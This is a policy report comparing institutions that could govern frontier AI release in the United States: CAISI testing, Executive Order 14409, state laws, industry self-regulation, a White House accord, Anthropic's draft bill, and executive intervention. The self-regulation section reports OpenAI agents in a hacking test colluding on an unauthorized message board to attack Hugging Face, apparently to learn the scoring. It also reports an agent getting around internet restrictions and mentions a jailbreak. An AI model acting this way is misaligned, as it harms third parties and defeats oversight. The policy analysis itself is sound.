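# Governing Frontier AI in the United States by Independent Agency, Industry Self-Regulation or Case-by-Case Government Decision

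## The bodies that could decide, and who decides today

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose misuse or malfunction could cause large-scale harm. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier developers. Congress has never assigned anyone to decide whether such a model is safe to release. The serious candidates are a single independent expert agency, the developers themselves, the president's officials deciding case by case, and an industry body that writes binding rules under a government agency's supervision. For now, the United States relies on the developers' judgement, voluntary testing by a small federal office, occasional intervention from the executive branch and the laws of a few states.

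### Five tasks inside one decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Hospitals and banks would like early access to patch their own systems, but criminals would like access too. Someone must decide whether the developer releases the model, to whom, and on what conditions.

That decision involves five tasks. Someone has to set the standard for how much help to an attacker is too much and how to measure it. Someone has to test the model. Someone has to decide whether it can be released, which is separate from testing because it requires weighing the test results against the safeguards and the benefits. Someone has to enforce the decision if a developer ignores it. And someone has to hear appeals from developers who dispute the test or outsiders who dispute the approval.

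One body can do all five tasks, but much of the argument about institutions is about which tasks to keep apart. For example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, determines which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors and leaving the final decision with the government.

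The table shows who would do each task under the plain form of each institution. Actual proposals mix the columns.

| Task | Independent agency | Self-regulation | Case-by-case executive decision | Industry body under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The agency, after public comment | Each developer, or several jointly | Officials, sometimes only once the model exists | The body drafts, the supervising agency approves |
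| Test the model | Agency staff, or assessors the agency licenses | The developer, or a firm it hires | Government evaluators, with whatever access they can get | The body's staff, or assessors it accredits |
| Decide on release | The agency's commissioners | The developer's management or board | A department head or the White House | The body, within rules the agency has approved |
| Enforce | The agency, by orders and fines, with the courts behind it | The developer, on itself | Officials, with whatever existing power fits | The body disciplines its members; the agency steps in if it fails |
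| Hear appeals | The agency, then the federal courts | Nobody outside the industry | The same officials, informally; the courts where some statute allows it | The supervising agency, then the federal courts |

### The terms

An executive agency is a department or agency, such as the Commerce Department, whose head answers directly to the president. An independent agency is a federal body, usually a commission with several members, that Congress designed to be less subject to the president's control. Traditionally, Congress has done this by giving the members fixed terms and limiting the grounds for firing them. The standard example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets.

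Self-regulation means that developers set, check and enforce their own safety rules, alone or jointly, without binding government supervision. But people often use the word for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members while a government agency supervises it. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the firms that trade securities for customers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) stresses that FINRA relies heavily on government, because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law and the SEC oversees and approves its work. Without that law and the SEC, FINRA would be a trade association with its own rules.

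Rulemaking is how an agency turns a general instruction from Congress into specific obligations. In ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones before the rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs this process and lets courts review the result. An ad hoc decision, by contrast, is one that officials make about a single company or model without a standard and procedure published in advance.

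Licensing means that a company needs permission before it acts. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it based on evidence from clinical trials. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national standards, runs crash tests and publishes the results, but manufacturers certify their own compliance and do not wait for approval of each model. A government can therefore have a strong safety regulator without requiring licences, though people debating AI often treat "regulation" and "permission to release" as the same thing.

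Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress did, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state laws.

### Who decides in December 2026

Today, the decision to release a frontier model rests mostly with its developer. No federal official has to approve the release, and existing federal oversight depends largely on developers' consent.

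Its centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. NIST's page on the office is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents about its work still use the name CAISI.

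CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Developers give its evaluators access to models before release, often to versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can join, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and put CAISI's total at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been working with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements.

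CAISI's forty evaluations have given it substantial experience, and no other civilian office in the government has anything obviously comparable. But it does only one of the five tasks. Its agreements, as NIST describes them, support "voluntary product improvements", and they give CAISI no power to hold a model back. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that CAISI presents itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator.

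CAISI is also poorly equipped to do that one. Its first director of 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days. Tom's Hardware cites reporting that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, found that the office still had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

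In the same story, two unnamed former officials describe a recent request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office. That is thin sourcing for a serious matter, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Some people welcome the idea because closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money. CAISI is not independent in the sense defined above, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". It sits inside an executive agency, and as of May no statute gave it permanent standing, so its reporting line can change without a vote in Congress.

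Executive Order 14409 added a second channel, led by the NSA, that covers only cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, who receive it before the public does. The government and the developer then choose the partners together. All of this is optional, and the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. As is standard for executive orders, it also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that disputes its model's designation, or a hospital turned down as a trusted partner, cannot appeal under the order and would need to find grounds in some other law.

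Outsiders cannot easily judge how the channel works in detail. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Five weeks later the document was still not public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Before the framework was final, the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary design leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

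Leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The executive branch has also sometimes intervened directly. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. A temporary White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is now working on recommendations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that bills to replace these arrangements with a statute are before Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers both the scope and the timing of any new law uncertain with a Republican president in office (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

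### The state laws

The binding duties that do exist come from the states. Four laws in three states matter most for frontier developers.

| Law | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to state officials | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to state officials | 1 January 2027 |
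| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers hire independent auditors | Not yet in effect in early December 2026 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates and oversees independent verification organizations | Designations not yet begun in early December 2026 |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a summary published on the legal news site Mondaq in April 2026. WXXI News added in October that developers must register with the state from November 2026. The descriptions of the duties follow Ramzanali and Lenhart, who say the laws require only disclosure, incident reporting and outside checking. None of the laws lets a state official approve or refuse a release. They do affect the developer's own decision, because outsiders can hold a company to the safety framework it must publish.

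Of the two newer laws, the one in Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor, while under the one in California the state will decide who counts as a qualified assessor. An independent verification organization is a private body that checks a developer's safety measures under a government licence. The licence matters because a company that picks and pays its own examiner can shop for a lenient one if nobody vets the examiner.

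These laws have survived so far, but their future depends on federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order of December 2025 then told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal ones. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president and the commission cannot displace state law on their own (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He seems right about the president, since an executive order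 cannot by itself repeal a state statute. An agency's position is more complicated, because valid federal regulations can preempt state law when Congress has given the agency the authority. In the House, the lead Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting the bill's preemption clause as a floor, which would let states set stricter rules.

The case for one national rule is mainly about cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, warned at a panel on 1 December that states could adopt different definitions of the same AI product, with the heaviest burden on smaller firms. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states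 as places to experiment. But Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he wants states to keep only some issues, including children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and would have the federal government address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The release of a frontier model falls into that last category, so even a defender of state power would leave it to the federal government.

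### Six tests for an institution

Any candidate body should be judged first on whether it can test models itself or must rely on the developer's claims. Independent testing requires staff, computing power, secure facilities and access to the model with its safeguards off. Bodies outside industry start from a weak position. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry.

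An oversight body can lose its independence to the companies it oversees, which is called regulatory capture, or to a president who wants a favour done or an enemy punished. A design that protects against one may do nothing to prevent the other. Independence also conflicts with competence, because the people best able to evaluate frontier models have usually worked for the firms that build them. The brief tenure of Collin Burns is an example of this conflict.

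Equal treatment means that two models posing the same risk get the same decision, whoever made them. Published criteria are the main protection. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409, so a firm that does not get early access cannot tell whether it failed to meet a standard or was simply out of favour.

Public accountability means that outsiders can see the standard and the reasons for a decision, and can contest them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full report on how a model broke into a power grid's control system would help attackers. But a body can withhold the details of the attack and still publish the threshold, the result and the reasons.

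Speed matters because developers release new models every few months, and a notice-and-comment rule can easily take a year or more. While a decision is pending, defenders go without a tool they could use or, if the model is already on the market, people remain exposed to its dangers. Speed is the best argument for executive discretion and the usual objection to an agency. The case for an agency depends largely on whether it could apply its standards quickly, even if it took a long time to set them.

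The last consideration is enforceability, or what a body can do when a developer refuses to comply. It may have the power to delay a release, impose a fine or order a model withdrawn, though it may have to persuade a court first. CAISI's current testing agreements give it none of these powers, and a developer that dislikes the results can release the model anyway.

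## Judging industry self-regulation

No federal official has to approve a frontier model's release, so American developers already regulate themselves in most respects. Many people would keep roughly this arrangement, for better reasons than a general dislike of government.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that train them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further, arguing that nobody in government can or should try to work out what can be regulated, so the companies have to frame the rules.

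Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied to Johnson that by that reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or airplanes. Lieu has a point, because legislators can leave the technical work to an agency that hires experts.

A developer's access to its models is harder for an agency to match. The developer can watch a model throughout training, when many copies may be running inside the company and nobody outside has seen it. Government evaluators usually see a model shortly before release, on terms the developer has agreed to. This difference mattered in 2026, when some of the most alarming incidents happened inside the companies during training and testing, before an official who examined only finished models would have been involved.

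Developers can also change their rules in days. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the best argument for why this matters. He argues that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks well, and that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature methods. He would have companies publish rough "if-then commitments" to put certain safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. They would then try out each commitment, find its flaws and rewrite it, as they would an early version of a product. A government that wrote detailed rules too soon could lock in a bad method. Karnofsky would judge companies less on the rigour of their first attempt than on how often they revise it and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

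### Why a careful developer may still release too early

The managers who decide whether a model is safe are also responsible for the revenue that a delay would lose. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. If those figures are right, Anthropic has to pay for most of that infrastructure even if it has no new model to sell.

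A developer that regulates itself also controls the evidence about its own conduct. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares AI companies with Meta, which began setting up bodies to oversee its own conduct around 2018. In *Slippery slop*, Khan writes that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" in a television interview (IANS, *AI self-policing proven failure*). The Meta case supports her point about concealment, but one company's conduct can't show that self-regulation fails in every industry.

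Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation is not enough to make sure AI labs take decisions in the public interest, in his September 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He and Blair Levin had described the competitive side of the problem in Brookings' 2024 *With AI we need both competition and safety*, warning that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

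A simple game shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must choose at the same time whether to test it thoroughly or release it at once. The payoffs are invented and measure only what the developers get, not the effects on anyone else. If both test, each gets 3. If both release, each gets 2, because an accident at either company would put customers off both. If only one releases, it takes the market and gets 4, while the one still testing gets 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

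| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Promising to test doesn't change this, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

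If releasing without testing carries an expected penalty *p*, it earns 4 − *p* against a rival that tests and 2 − *p* against a rival that doesn't. Testing is better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1.

If outsiders detect a violation with probability *q* and impose a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *qF*, so *qF* must exceed 1. If they catch a quarter of violations, *F* must be more than 4, which is more than the developer's whole payoff from releasing alone. If they catch half, *F* only has to be more than 2. Better inspection can therefore replace harsher punishment, within limits.

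Developers compete repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation could in principle replace the penalty. Suppose each developer tests until the other cheats, then stops testing for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values future rounds as much as the present one, it gains nothing overall by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. But this only works if each developer can see whether the other cheated. It also fails if a developer believes that winning the current round would put it permanently ahead, as some believe about AI that can build better AI.

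The game assumes that developers would prefer a world in which everyone tests. Their public statements fit this assumption. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes as a break with the industry's old standard of self-reporting. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December all three companies had called for strict limits, and had done so on the same day. Companies in this game would ask for such limits, but they might also ask because they expect to write the limits themselves. Anthropic's draft bill, discussed below, gives some reason to suspect this.

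### What developers promised and what they did

The first national attempt at self-regulation came in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. Eight more joined in September and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), President Biden then issued an executive order that built on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no statute replaced it.

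The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the government should regulate in the public interest and not compromise with companies. She was also uneasy about the attention the commitments gave to future risks, such as models using tools or copying themselves. The companies had promised "significant attention" to how models interact with other systems and use tools, which is where the trouble came from three years later.

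Anthropic had for years made a more specific promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, a developer that tests while its rival releases gets 1 instead of 2, so it makes sense for a developer to promise a pause only when it is ahead. But races are often close, and a pause would matter most in a close race. The episode also exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's argument, because a company that can improve its rules within days can weaken them just as fast, and a count of revisions doesn't show which it has done.

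Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

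OpenAI did not catch this itself, even though it had better access to its agents than any government agency could have had. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* notes that the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This failure damages the case for self-regulation more than a bad release decision would have, because developers should have their greatest advantage over outsiders in monitoring during training and testing.

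The companies' next actions count in favour of self-regulation. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also held back a new model that did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks and permissions, as IANS and others reported. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, then moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

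Nobody ordered the developers to do any of this, and it was expensive. It also differed from the simple game, in which no developer ever waits alone, probably because the real payoffs had changed. After July, another accident could have brought lawsuits, resignations and a much harsher law. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". If that is why the developers paused, the threat of government action deserves some of the credit.

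Anthropic plans a much shorter wait for itself than its chief executive wants the law to require, which suggests that competition still affects what the company will do voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. A company may have good reasons to start with a short trial, but a developer that feared losing ground would also accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

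### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing" and "group policing". The table follows the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

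| Clause | What each company promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | To take responsibility for developing its own technology safely | Who decides what is safe |
| First layer | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they do not hack systems in unintended ways | Which results should stop training or a release |
| Second layer | To have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How soon, and whether work stops in the meantime |
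| Third layer | To have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who reads the report |
| Fourth layer | To have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Whether the committee can block a release |
| Joint standards | To meet the other companies regularly and set standards and best practices | What happens to a company that rejects or ignores a standard |
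| Later law | To carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them | When a law should follow, and what it should contain |

The first layer is better than much of what came before it because it covers training as well as deployment. It also names the kind of failure that hit Hugging Face. Board committees are useful too, because a director who has received a bad audit report can't later claim ignorance, and a shareholder or prosecutor may ask what the committee did about it.

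The third layer is weaker than it appears, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer aims to catch half of all attempts by its agents to reach the open internet. If its monitors catch half, the auditor can truthfully report that they work. The public cares about whether half is enough, but the accord does not assign anyone outside the company to decide that.

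The joint standards might eventually fill that gap, but competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law, as Ramos notes in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*. Khan objects that the government's main domestic role under Amodei's plan would be to exempt the companies from that law. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, but Ramos asks who would select them.

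Opinion on the accord is less divided than the headlines suggest. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". The libertarian Cato Institute was broadly favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that the accord leaves other questions of governance unanswered. Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Supporters and critics can both be right, because the signatories agreed on who should monitor the controls but left each company to decide how strong the controls must be.

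A signatory can leave the accord without paying a fine or losing a licence. However, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one could face a case. Such a case would punish the false statement, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that openly announced it was dropping the audit, much as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

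### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft is useful evidence because it shows which rules a developer with a reputation for caution proposed when it wrote them itself, although they would be binding law rather than self-regulation.

Some provisions of the draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress would impose real obligations. Large developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress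 a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting.

That payment rule stops a developer from openly buying a good report, but the developer can still shop for a lenient evaluator. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce would never have the power to set standards for auditors.

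Anthropic's draft bill would make it difficult for the government to stop a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that even then, only Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also displace state laws on frontier AI, including those in California,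 New York and Illinois, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and took its damage threshold from California law. He promised to narrow the clause on state laws. He defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking models because officials could abuse the power, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That seems hard to reconcile with Baker Botts's reading that the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, so the final wording of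 any such clause would matter a great deal.

Mowshowitz replies that for dangers nobody can undo, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, and there is good reason to, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June. Hashim thinks that experience explains much of the draft. It would explain the judge's role, but it is harder to see how it explains letting evaluators certify themselves.

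Ramzanali and Lenhart treat the leak as a sign that self-regulation can't work on its own. The draft supports the slightly narrower conclusion that even a developer that takes the risks seriously will protect its business when it writes the rules. Public criticism led the company to change its proposal. On 30 November, six weeks after the first version, Amodei published an outline with mandatory testing by the government or licensed evaluators, limits that could block training as well as release, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judges the outline more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

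### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries tried self-regulation under different conditions, which makes them useful to compare. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the programme's first decade it did not require outside certification or expel members that fell short.

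Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants must report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They used reports from 1987 to 1996, which covered years before and after the programme began, and adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

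Membership was not random, which limits what the study can prove. Firms with the worst pollution may also have had the hardest clean-up ahead of them. But the pattern matches the game's prediction for when breaking a promise carries no penalty. It also raises the worry that a weak programme attracts companies that need a better reputation, and that customers can't easily tell them from companies that have earned one.

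Self-regulation looks more encouraging in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, public support for nuclear energy was 46 percent, down from 69 percent two years earlier, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One operator's failure had hurt all the operators, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from each company to inspect the others' plants.

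The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) credits INPO with making plants safer and more profitable over nearly five decades. The writer sits on INPO's advisory board, and the article gives no accident or performance figures. INPO's effect is hard to measure because every American operator joined, so researchers cannot make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made. It is also hard to measure because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island too.

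The commission could also close a plant, which INPO could not do. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting it to change. The company listened only after the shutdown. INPO's president then sent the board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

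Self-regulation is harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators in 1979. Most American utilities then had local monopolies, so they could not take a neighbour's customers by skimping on safety. In the game's terms, they had no payoff of 4 for moving first. Nuclear inspectors also had an easier job, because a reactor is much harder to hide than a copy of a model.

### When self-regulation works

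The *Los Angeles Times* article separates two jobs that are often grouped together as "regulation". The first is learning about new risks and sharing the lessons, and the second is imposing rules and punishing those who break them. Companies have done the first job well when an accident at one firm would harm them all, and frontier developers are in that position now. Whatever institution Congress chooses, these developers should keep inventing safety tests, inspect one another's controls and report near misses.

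Self-regulation can do the second job only if three conditions hold. Every company that could gain by undercutting the rest must take part. Someone independent of the developers must be able to detect violations. And a company must lose more than it gains by breaking the rules or withdrawing from them. The accord partly meets the first condition, since it covers most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or any foreign developer. Outside auditors could help meet the second if the companies did not choose them or control their reports. The signatories did nothing to meet the third.

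Courts could impose some of the penalties that self-regulation lacks. Khan lists product liability, consumer protection and computer crime laws that already apply to AI companies. The Dispatch warns that private governance depends on the threat of such enforcement, and that a government that leaves oversight to companies may lose the expertise it would need to step in. Industry bodies under a federal supervisor, such as FINRA, are meant to keep that threat in place.

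But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no court can collect more than a company has. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty in the game had to exceed everything the developer stood to gain. No fine or damages award can be large enough to deter a harm that would bankrupt the developer. The only remaining safeguard is someone with the power to stop the model beforehand, and under self-regulation only the developer has that power.

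## Judging case-by-case decisions by the executive

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of its new model at officials' request. These cases are the best evidence of what the executive branch does when it decides on its own, one company at a time.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

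Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 and offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to block the most dangerous requests. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

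At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

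Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain how. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a single, narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

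The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. He describes the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says the testers found a few minor, already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any jailbreak.

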